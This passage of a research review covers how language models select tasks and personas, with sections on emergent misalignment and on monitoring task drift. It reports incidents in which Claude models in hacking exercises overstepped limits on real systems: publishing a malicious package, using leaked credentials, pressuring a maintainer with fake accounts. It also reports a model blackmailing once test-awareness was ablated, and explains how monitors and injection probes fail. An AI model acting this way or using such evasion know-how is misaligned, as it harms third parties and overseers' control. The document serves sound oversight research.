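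Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. As demonstrations of ordinary word tasks accumulated, the models' states moved toward the matching task vector, while states for unnatural variants of these tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors. This evidence is only observational. The angle alone does not show that pretrained models use a second mode, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

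### Committing to one option

Graded support could still turn into a firm commitment partway through the network. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for this by giving Claude a word that was a mixture of two countries:

input vector = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer they measured the state's position on a line from 0 (pure B) to 1 (pure A).

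In the early layers, this position rose smoothly with α. From about the layer where the J-space begins to have meaningful content, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them when α crossed a threshold. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the position for most individual prompts was close to one country or the other.

Gradual amplification across layers could produce a sharp commitment of this kind without a separate component that chooses between the options. If five successive layers each doubled the log odds, a lead of 55% to 45% would grow to 99.8% to 0.2%. The test also concerns which country the input names, rather than which task to perform, and the outcome may be different for tasks. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues on other models, several tasks still had substantial support at the output.

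A second experiment tested something closer to choosing what to do. Claude read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, along with a statement that the latest outcome had made it either "happy" or "sad". It then had to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and answer with one letter. The J-lens showed words like "repeat" and "continuation" after the happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after the sad one, although both strategies appeared in both prompts. When the researchers swapped these J-space contents between the prompts, the answer changed from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad one.

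The model therefore carries its chosen strategy in internal states that an experimenter can change. But the swap bypasses whatever earlier process turned "happy" into "repeat". The paper presents this as an example and gives no success rate over many such choices.

### Instructions that contradict each other

Some conflicts should be resolved by who gave each instruction rather than by the amount of evidence for each task. For example, a developer may require JSON answers in the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. If the user then asks for plain text, the model should normally follow the developer's instruction, however often the user repeats the request.

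Models are often bad at following an instruction when a more obvious cue suggests a different answer. *CogBattery* (2026), a comparison of models and people on psychological tests, includes a text version of the Stroop test, which requires naming a color and ignoring the word. When word and color conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. The gap was much smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

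Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as bulleted against numbered lists. Each instruction appeared in the system prompt in half the trials and in the user's message in the other half. The models almost always followed a single instruction, but when two conflicted, they followed the one in the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, even lower than one would expect from how it resolved the same conflicts when both instructions were in the user's message.

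A probe on Llama's state at the end of the prompt predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only which conflict the prompt contained and how it was worded reached 80%, so the state contained information beyond these features. But the best probe read a late layer, where the state may already represent the first word of the answer, so its accuracy does not reveal what decided the outcome.

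Steering gives better evidence. The researchers trained a probe on each of four conflicts, averaged the four directions and added the result at layer 12. Among coherent answers, the share that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. For lists and opening greetings, this worked whichever instruction was in the system prompt, as expected if the direction represents whose instruction the model follows. For JSON and verb tense, it worked only when one particular instruction of the two was in the system prompt, so in those conflicts the direction may have favored a particular kind of output.

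A general mechanism for resolving conflicts between instructions should also respond to other signs of authority. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, compared conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts between a CEO and an intern, a scientific journal and a personal blog, and a majority and a minority. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe directions for the three social conflicts resembled one another, but the direction for system and user was almost unrelated to them. This is only weak evidence against a single signal for all conflicts, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that three standard methods of fitting a probe gave very different directions even for the same outcome.

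### Heads that choose between sources

The closest thing to a dedicated mechanism for choosing between tasks comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave such models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, and told them which of the two to use.

The shallow layers copied information from both sources to the instruction tokens without favoring either. The logit lens at these tokens predicted which source the models would follow no better than chance there, but in deeper layers it favored the correct source in over 95% of the cases that the models answered correctly. Blocking attention from the answer to the instruction tokens severely disrupted the choice, while blocking direct attention from the answer to the picture or passage had little effect. The models apparently chose a source at the instruction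 tokens and then passed that choice to the answer.

Much of the models' ability to use the requested source depended on a small number of deep attention heads. Blocking 5% of the heads the researchers had identified made the models much worse at using that source but preserved their general abilities with images and language. Strengthening the heads corrected up to about 60% of failures. The heads meet two of the four tests for an executive, because they settle a conflict and altering them changes the models' behavior. They determine which source an answer comes from, but the experiments do not show whether they also determine which task the models perform, such as translation or giving antonyms.

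An instruction can also conflict with demonstrations, as when "Translate into French" precedes a list of antonyms. Davidson and colleagues found that the top attention heads for instructions and for demonstrations were mostly different, so the competing tasks may interact only in later layers. They may instead interact in the instruction heads, which were more useful for demonstrations than the demonstration heads were for instructions.

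### Competition, arbitration or both

The evidence supports graded competition between tasks, with specialized components resolving some conflicts, but it does not support a single mechanism that resolves them all. Demonstrations that mix two tasks produce mixed task vectors and mixed predictions, and a stray rule can keep substantial support until the last layers. When an instruction specifies which source to use, a few attention heads seem to enforce it. These heads could also work by competition, adding support for one source until it outweighs the other.

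Most of these studies examine only one kind of conflict, so they could not have found a general arbiter even if one existed. To look for one, an experimenter would need a single model that handles images and text, and four kinds of conflict: mixed demonstrations, an instruction against demonstrations, a system prompt against a user, and a picture against a passage. For each kind, the experimenter would use activation patching to find the heads that most affect which side the model follows. Each task would have to appear on both sides of the conflict, because otherwise a head that favors one task, such as writing JSON, could look like an arbiter.

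The experimenter would then ablate the heads found with one kind of conflict and test the model on the other three, and on prompts that support only one task. If the ablation disrupted the choice in all four kinds of conflict but left single tasks intact, the heads would be a general arbiter. If it disrupted the choice in only one kind, the model would have several specialized arbiters. If every ablation that changed the winner also made the model worse at the losing task on its own, the tasks would probably be competing directly, without an arbiter.

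## Whether the same mechanisms select a character or a way of reasoning

Most experiments on task vectors use tasks that the model completes by writing one word. The choices that matter for oversight shape a whole conversation, such as which character a chatbot plays, whether it reasons at length before answering, and whether it treats a situation as real or as a test. Researchers have found directions in the residual stream for character traits and for kinds of reasoning step, and adding these directions changes behavior much as adding a function vector does. But steering works for so many properties that this similarity alone is weak evidence of a common mechanism.

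### Extracting a character trait

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced the usual way to extract a trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe how it works:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait, and the other discourages it.
2. Combine every prompt with 20 questions likely to bring out the trait, which gives 200 responses.
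3. Average the model's state at one layer over all the tokens of each response, then over the responses of each kind.
4. Subtract the average without the trait from the average with it, as for many other steering vectors.

Some models do not follow the system prompt, so a second language model usually scores each response for the trait from 0 to 100. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applied the method to Llama 3.2 3B and kept only responses that scored above 50 under prompts meant to elicit the trait or below 50 under prompts meant to discourage it. To steer a model, the experimenter adds the vector at every token of the response.

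Izawa and colleagues traced six persona vectors to attention heads in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored each head by how much it contributed to the persona vector in its layer's output. In each model, three heads in a single layer stood out across the traits, and steering only these heads made the traits much stronger. This resembles Todd's finding that a few heads serve many tasks. However, the heads mainly affect style, and a head that makes a response sound passionate or humorous does not necessarily determine the model's character.

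Persona vectors, like function vectors, depend on the form of the text they come from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared vectors extracted from descriptions, dialogue and narration, and found cosine similarities below 0.5 between them. The vectors still transferred to some extent between forms. In Apertus 8B, steering with narration vectors had an average effect of 23.0 on prompts that describe a character, close to the 25.9 for description vectors, although the effects varied widely between prompts.

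### The misaligned-persona features

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of about 6,000 examples, containing either insecure code or wrong advice about a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to get money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

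The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's states before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehavior. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misbehavior. They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) that ask the model to play a role. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned copies.

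But a single feature does not explain all of the misbehavior. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding a feature for sarcasm produced them. None of the fine-tuned copies showed the same mix of misbehavior that adding any one feature produced.

The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misbehavior appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This could be the same pattern that Bigelow and colleagues found with demonstrations, in which support builds gradually and behavior changes suddenly. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehavior.

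In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they traced the features to a million web documents, they found many stories about villains and domination.

Researchers find these features by comparing a misaligned model with the original, so the features might only describe a model that is already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned copy exists and comparing them with random ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. To test this, the paper proposes repeating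 the harmful fine-tuning while training the model to preserve the base model's answers to questionnaires in various roles. If the model still became harmful, a shift toward a harmful character would be enough to explain the misbehavior.

### The Assistant as a default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters on a larger scale, in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to play 275 roles, generated 1,200 responses per role, and averaged the model's states over the responses that fit the role. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default character, the helpful Assistant, was near the consultant end. The researchers then defined a direction that measures how close a model is to this default:

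Assistant Axis = average state as the Assistant − average state in other roles

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on the identity of a role they were told to play. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

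The axis measures distance from the default Assistant but does not identify the character that has replaced it. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all roles, a model's position after a role prompt correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a harmful question in the next turn.

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models close to the default. They measured the state's position p along the axis v (scaled to length 1) and raised it whenever it fell below a threshold τ:

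new state = old state + (τ − p)v, if p < τ

In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers added the axis to base models, which have not been trained as assistants, the models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists and consultants.

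### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, combines these findings into a general account. A model that predicts text has to predict the people in it, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, every training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response.

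Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code when nobody has asked for it. Each such example would multiply the odds that the assistant is malicious by 10. If the user has asked for insecure code, both assistants would write it, so the odds stay the same. Consistent with this, the model does not become broadly misaligned in experiments where researchers reword the training prompts to request insecure code.

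This is the Bayesian account of in-context learning applied to training, with characters in place of tasks. Like that account, it does not specify what selects the character. Marks and colleagues discuss several possibilities. The model may only simulate characters, and all goals may belong to them. Alternatively, training may also create a simple "router" that picks the character. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might search its characters for one that holds the user's attention, even if none of them has that goal. A router would be close to an executive, but the essay presents it as a hypothesis and does not identify any component that picks the character.

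The essay includes one experiment in which the Assistant's preferences affected text outside its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that promised a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Either a router or a simulator that has become biased toward outcomes the Assistant prefers could produce this result, and Marks and colleagues do not think it settles the question.

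### Learning when to reason

Thinking models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether their training adds new skills or teaches them when to use skills that the base model already has. In a version revised for a 2026 conference, they compare nine thinking models with their base models, using a hybrid of the two:

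1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step.
2. For each kind, gradient descent finds a vector that moves the base model's predictions toward the thinking model's.
3. The base model writes the answer. Wherever the two models would write different tokens, the thinking model's internal state determines which kind of step comes next, and the experimenter adds the matching vector to the base model.

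The hybrid's success is the share of the difference in accuracy that it makes up:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) ÷ (thinking − base)

The table compares three thinking models that started from the same base model, Qwen2.5 32B, on a set of 500 math problems.

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
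| R1-Distill | Imitating another model's reasoning | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of math problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers. They recovered 11% for the four trained only by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while imitation changes the skills themselves. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

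In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap with the right kind of step but only 20 to 28% with a random one. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. In the hybrids for models trained by reinforcement learning, steering affected only about 5 to 12% of tokens.

However, the thinking model has to run alongside the base model throughout, because it determines where to steer and which vector to use. The experiment therefore shows how much the timing of reasoning steps matters, but not how the thinking model determines that timing. It also concerns the choice of the next step, not the choice of whether to reason at length, on which the steering experiments by Liu and colleagues were inconclusive.

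### Extraction, duration and origin

Researchers have derived function vectors and persona vectors differently, mostly out of habit. Todd and colleagues built function vectors by ranking attention heads by their causal effects, while persona vectors come from contrasting prompts. But Nadaf extracted task vectors by contrasting prompts, Adler and colleagues found function-vector heads without causal ranking, and Izawa and colleagues traced persona vectors to heads.

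A more important difference is in the controls. Shuffling the labels of demonstrations removes only the relation between inputs and labels, whereas malicious and kind responses differ in vocabulary, tone and content. Because activations are averaged over the whole response, a persona vector may partly represent what the model has already written instead of what made it write that way.

Averaging over a whole response also makes it hard to tell how long a character state lasts. Li and colleagues found that function vectors, like task vectors, usually work only at the colon just before an answer. A character state might similarly be active at only a few important tokens, and the average would look the same as if it were active throughout the response.

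Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested prompts that combine a character with a task, such as a doctor reviewing a business plan, in three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Just before the answer, the combined change in the model's state was close to the sum of the separate changes:

change from both ≈ change from the character + change from the task

But one state could not replace the description of the character. In Gemma 2 2B, Xu inserted the state from the full prompt into a prompt that described only "a thoughtful person", which closed about 13% of the gap between the two prompts' predictions for the next ten tokens. In another test, 16 of 24 answers contained words typical of the character. When Xu subtracted the character's part from the state but left the description in the prompt, 15 still did. Without the description, only one did. The model apparently kept retrieving the character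 from the description through attention.

This result also weakens the evidence for addition. If removing the character's part at that position has little effect, replacing the state there with an imperfect sum may have little effect too.

Models may also work out their character again at each turn of a conversation. In simulated conversations by Lu and colleagues, the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the Assistant Axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous turn. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who helped with insider trading, then drifted back toward the Assistant as the user asked for ordinary explanations. Conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness moved models away from the Assistant, perhaps because each new message pushed them in that direction.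 The evidence is limited because the researchers did not measure how much knowing the previous position improves a prediction based on the latest message.

The clearest difference is that a function vector forms from the prompt, while a model has a default character before it reads any prompt. But prompts and training seem to act on the same directions. The toxic persona feature responds to both role-play jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, and Marks and colleagues report that system prompts, examples and training data can all strengthen persona vectors. Reasoning steps also depend on both, since training determines when a model takes each step, and the problem and the reasoning so far determine which step comes next.

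### One kind of mechanism or several

The most direct evidence for a common mechanism comes from Yan and colleagues, who applied the same analysis to word tasks and to characters. They built vectors for three characters from statements each might make, then gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts listing up to 128 statements from one character. As statements were added, that character's share of the model's state rose from one third to 0.95, much as a task's weight rises with demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues developed their equation for demonstrations and steering mainly on characters, including psychopathic and narcissistic ones. Evidence for a character and evidence for a task therefore seem to affect models in a similar way. But two separate mechanisms could produce this similarity, and Yan and colleagues have not tested whether changing a character's share changes the model's output.

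One argument against a common mechanism is that a character affects how the model uses other information. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction that tracks how much a model favors a task. In the default Assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but it becomes strongly active for phishing when the model plays an evil character. A direction that tracks whether a statement is true also depends on the character. This suggests that the character influences how the model evaluates a task, and there is no obvious reason an antonym vector would do the same. However, most researchers have tested only whether function vectors produce the right answer, so similar effects could have gone unnoticed.

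A model probably selects characters and simple tasks through similar processes, adding up evidence and activating abilities it already has, but there is little reason to think that the two share the same components. The case that it selects a way of reasoning like this is weaker, because Venhoff and colleagues did not locate what determines the next reasoning step.

Davidson and colleagues ranked task heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and Izawa and colleagues identified persona heads in the same model, so an easy first step would be to compare the two lists. A better test would use a large thinking model and prompts that vary the character, the task and the amount of reasoning independently. The experimenter would use the same causal method to rank the heads that affect each choice, then ablate each group and measure the effect on all three choices. If ablating the task heads changed the task but not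 the character, and ablating the character heads did the reverse, the two mechanisms would be separate. If the same heads controlled all three choices, and the model could still carry out each behavior when steered into it after those heads were ablated, the model would have a common selector.

The experimenter would also need to repeat the ablations with the default Assistant and no system prompt. If the ablations disrupted characters described in a prompt but not the Assistant, the model would need a different mechanism to maintain the character it acquired in training.

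## Whether task selection can be monitored

A monitor checks a model's activity and raises an alert when something seems to be going wrong. To oversee task selection, it would have to detect task drift, in which a model departs from the user's task. This can happen when the model follows instructions inside a document. The monitor would also have to detect when a model is working on its assigned task but has misread its situation. In 2026, several Claude models attacked real organizations because they had misread their situations.

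### Exercises that reached real systems

Anthropic described four such incidents in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026). Each involved a capture-the-flag exercise, a fictional scenario in which a model has to find secret data on a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

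Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious Python package that it expected a user in the exercise to install. It spent most of the run's 1,881 actions trying to upload the package to PyPI, the real public repository for Python software. After it succeeded, 15 outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation.

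An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, broke into a neighboring system that it mistook for part of the contest, and stopped when it recognized a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with almost the same name as its fictional target and recognized that the company was real, but wrongly assumed that it was part of the exercise.

All the models kept trying to solve the exercise, so a monitor that only compared their goals with the assigned ones would have found nothing wrong. A model's internal states can show how it represents its situation, but not whether that representation is true. "This network is simulated" is correct in most exercises, so detecting that representation doesn't show that the model is wrong. The monitor also needs information from outside the model, such as a network log showing that traffic has reached the public internet.

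Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate instance of the model, without the surrounding context, and these instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, however, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Recognizing the evidence did not make the model stop, either. The researchers returned to the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added signs that the system was real. In 88% of continuations, the model then wrote that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, much as before. It abandoned its original route only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet.

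The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found an even wider gap after its own incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

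Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run with simulated tools. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary that the model works from when its context gets too long, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. When the summary also contained a section instructing it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

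Recognition therefore does not determine selection in this model, which is far more capable than those in most experiments on task vectors. A probe for whether the model represents its target as real could be perfectly accurate and still fail to predict the attack. However, the model may have formed some of these judgments only because someone asked. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of seven models continued attacks they said would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap between answer and behavior when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

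### Monitors that read the transcript

Anthropic tested its existing monitors on the incidents involving Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the research model. Classifiers that detect cyberattacks would have stopped all three, but they respond to hacking of any kind, and evaluators switch them off when hacking is the assigned task. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because that run looked more like an ordinary exercise.

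An offline monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts afterward, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. It had treated the actions as permitted because the chain of thought repeatedly described the environment as simulated.

The same monitor caught the research model only because it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model had noticed and described the harm it was doing, so hiding the reasoning from the monitor is not a general solution. Running the monitor both with and without the chain of thought would have caught all three incidents, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Anthropic also reports that newer monitors, built to block escapes from test environments as they happen, catch these behaviors reliably.

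### Probes for task drift

A monitor that reads internal states does not have to trust the model's own account. The best-known early example comes from Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, who recorded a model's internal state twice, once after it had read only the user's task and again after it had also read the outside text:

change = state after the whole input − state after the user's task alone

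Researchers trained a classifier to detect whether outside text contained an injected task, using the change in the model's internal state after it read the text. Subtracting the earlier state removes much of what is specific to the user's request and leaves mainly the effect of the new text. The original method also added a prompt that primes the model to attend to instructions, though the researchers found that this may not be necessary. A simple linear classifier separated text with injected tasks from text without them almost perfectly, but the models tested, such as Mistral 7B, are now years out of date.

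Agents are harder to monitor because they read many tool outputs over a long run. Dong and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on such agents to detect attacks and reported AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Companies already use such probes, and Anthropic runs them on tool outputs in many of its products.

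Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that these scores can be very misleading. The usual test takes its harmless cases from other moments in the attacked runs, so they differ from the attacks in timing and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length in the conversation, and nothing from inside the model, scored 0.91 to 0.98.

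They then built fairer comparisons for six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, using simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the formatting of an attack but contains a harmless notice. They also trained a new probe whose harmless examples included clean twins and look-alikes. The table gives the median share of cases each probe flagged at its default threshold.

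| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe responded mostly to the point in the conversation and to any text that looked like an instruction. The new probe also used a different type of classifier, but this explains little of the improvement on look-alikes, because the same classifier trained on the usual data still flagged 95% of them in familiar applications.

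Using internal states gave only a modest advantage over using the text alone. A simple classifier that counts words in the latest tool output, trained on the same improved data, distinguished attacks from their matched clean versions at least as well as the probe. The probe was better at catching plain-text attacks, and its threshold transferred better to new applications. With thresholds set on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications, while the text classifier caught 38%. With thresholds set on the new application's own traffic, the text classifier caught 87% and the probe caught 74%.

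These probes are also labeled by whether the agent has read an injected instruction, which is slightly different from whether it has drifted from its task. The agents obeyed the main type of attack in only 9 to 30% of runs, so a probe that matched its labels perfectly would raise most of its alerts about agents that had stayed on task. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents a detector based on an agent's logged actions, cites one system, BASIS, that tries to separate attacks a model would resist from those that would succeed. But even a probe that did this perfectly might have missed the 2026 incidents, because nobody had injected a task.

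### False alarms when failures are rare

A probe's accuracy on a balanced test says little about how often its alerts will be right in use. Suppose that 100 of a million runs drift, and that a probe detects 99% of these but also flags 1% of the others:

correct alerts = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alerts = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alerts that are correct = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Only about one alert in a hundred is correct. Detecting every drifted run would add just one correct alert. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alerts to be correct.

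The problem gets worse if the probe checks every action. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per action, a harmless run as long as Mythos 5's would set off about 19 false alarms. Anyone who reports a false-alarm rate therefore has to specify whether it is per action or per run.

A probe with many false alarms can still be a useful first filter. In the example, it reduces a million runs to about 10,100 that need a second check. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the probe, it would leave about 98 correct alerts and 100 false ones. But the mistakes may not be independent. If the second check is a language model that reads the chain of thought, reasoning like Mythos 5's could lead it to dismiss the most important alerts.

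Kale and Vishwanath estimated how long the follow-up checks for such a filter would take. They assumed that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, which is 100 times the rate in the example, and that each follow-up check takes one second. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would require about 88 hours of checking per million outputs, and the new probe about 21.

Real failures can be far rarer than 100 in a million. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. Many of the transcripts came from tasks unrelated to hacking, so we can't infer from these counts how often models misbehave in comparable exercises.

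### Words in the workspace

A probe can detect only the kind of failure its designers had in mind. The J-lens, which lists the words that an internal state disposes a model to say, is more open-ended. Gurnee and colleagues used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to audit models for reasoning that the models had not written down.

In a test that gave a model the opportunity to commit blackmail, the lens showed words for leverage and threats before the model decided what to do. It showed "injection" as a model read search results that the researchers had planted, and "fake" when a model fabricated a bug. Among models deliberately trained to misbehave, it showed "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

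The "injection" case comes closest to a monitor for task drift, because the word describes the text's status rather than its topic. However, these cases were selected, so they show that the lens can reveal such reasoning, but not how often it would miss it or show the same words in harmless runs.

The lens also revealed when a model recognized that it was being tested, through words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues ablated these representations in the blackmail test, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. The model's good behavior had depended partly on recognizing the test. Ablation can disturb other processing too, so the 7% rate doesn't estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real company.

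This kind of recognition makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers could not determine whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. Repeating the ablation on the newer models in these exercises would help distinguish between these explanations.

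An alert on the word "fake" would be ambiguous. It could mean that the model is making something up, that it has correctly recognized a test, or that it has mistaken a real system for a simulated one. The last may not be very rare. OpenAI has reported a simulation-awareness rate of 0.76% in its internal deployment traffic. If that rate applied to whole runs, a monitor for statements about being in a simulation would flag 7,600 runs in every million, most of them presumably harmless.

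### Descriptions in sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), from May 2026, turn a model's internal state into a paragraph of text, which can express relations that a list of words cannot. Mythos 5 once assumed in its reasoning that the simulation contained a source of cryptocurrency for players, while the NLA text described the wallet the model had found as real, funded and unprotected.

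Anthropic examined 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely a state resembles the average state that comes before a given word. Words of doubt such as "probably" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down.

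The researchers regard this evidence as inconclusive. NLAs can confabulate, fluently describing things the state does not contain. The J-lens avoids this problem because it ranks words by a fixed calculation, but it does not connect them in a sentence. Anthropic puts more weight on a finding when the NLA and the template lens agree.

An NLA may also describe what the model is writing rather than why. Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated in 2,430 answers, and in 103 of them the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalizing. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification" could be a fair summary of the text. Even if all 103 readings were correct, a monitor that relied on them would not have flagged the other 96% of these answers.

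### Where internal monitors may fail

The J-lens can miss behavior that a model has practiced enough to carry out automatically. Claude broke lines of text at the right width without any readable numbers in its J-space, and a bad habit acquired in training might be just as hard to detect there. Treating an environment as simulated could become such a habit. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models toward that conclusion whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. In the PyPI incident, the model wrote out this conclusion many times, but a later model might act on it without writing it down.

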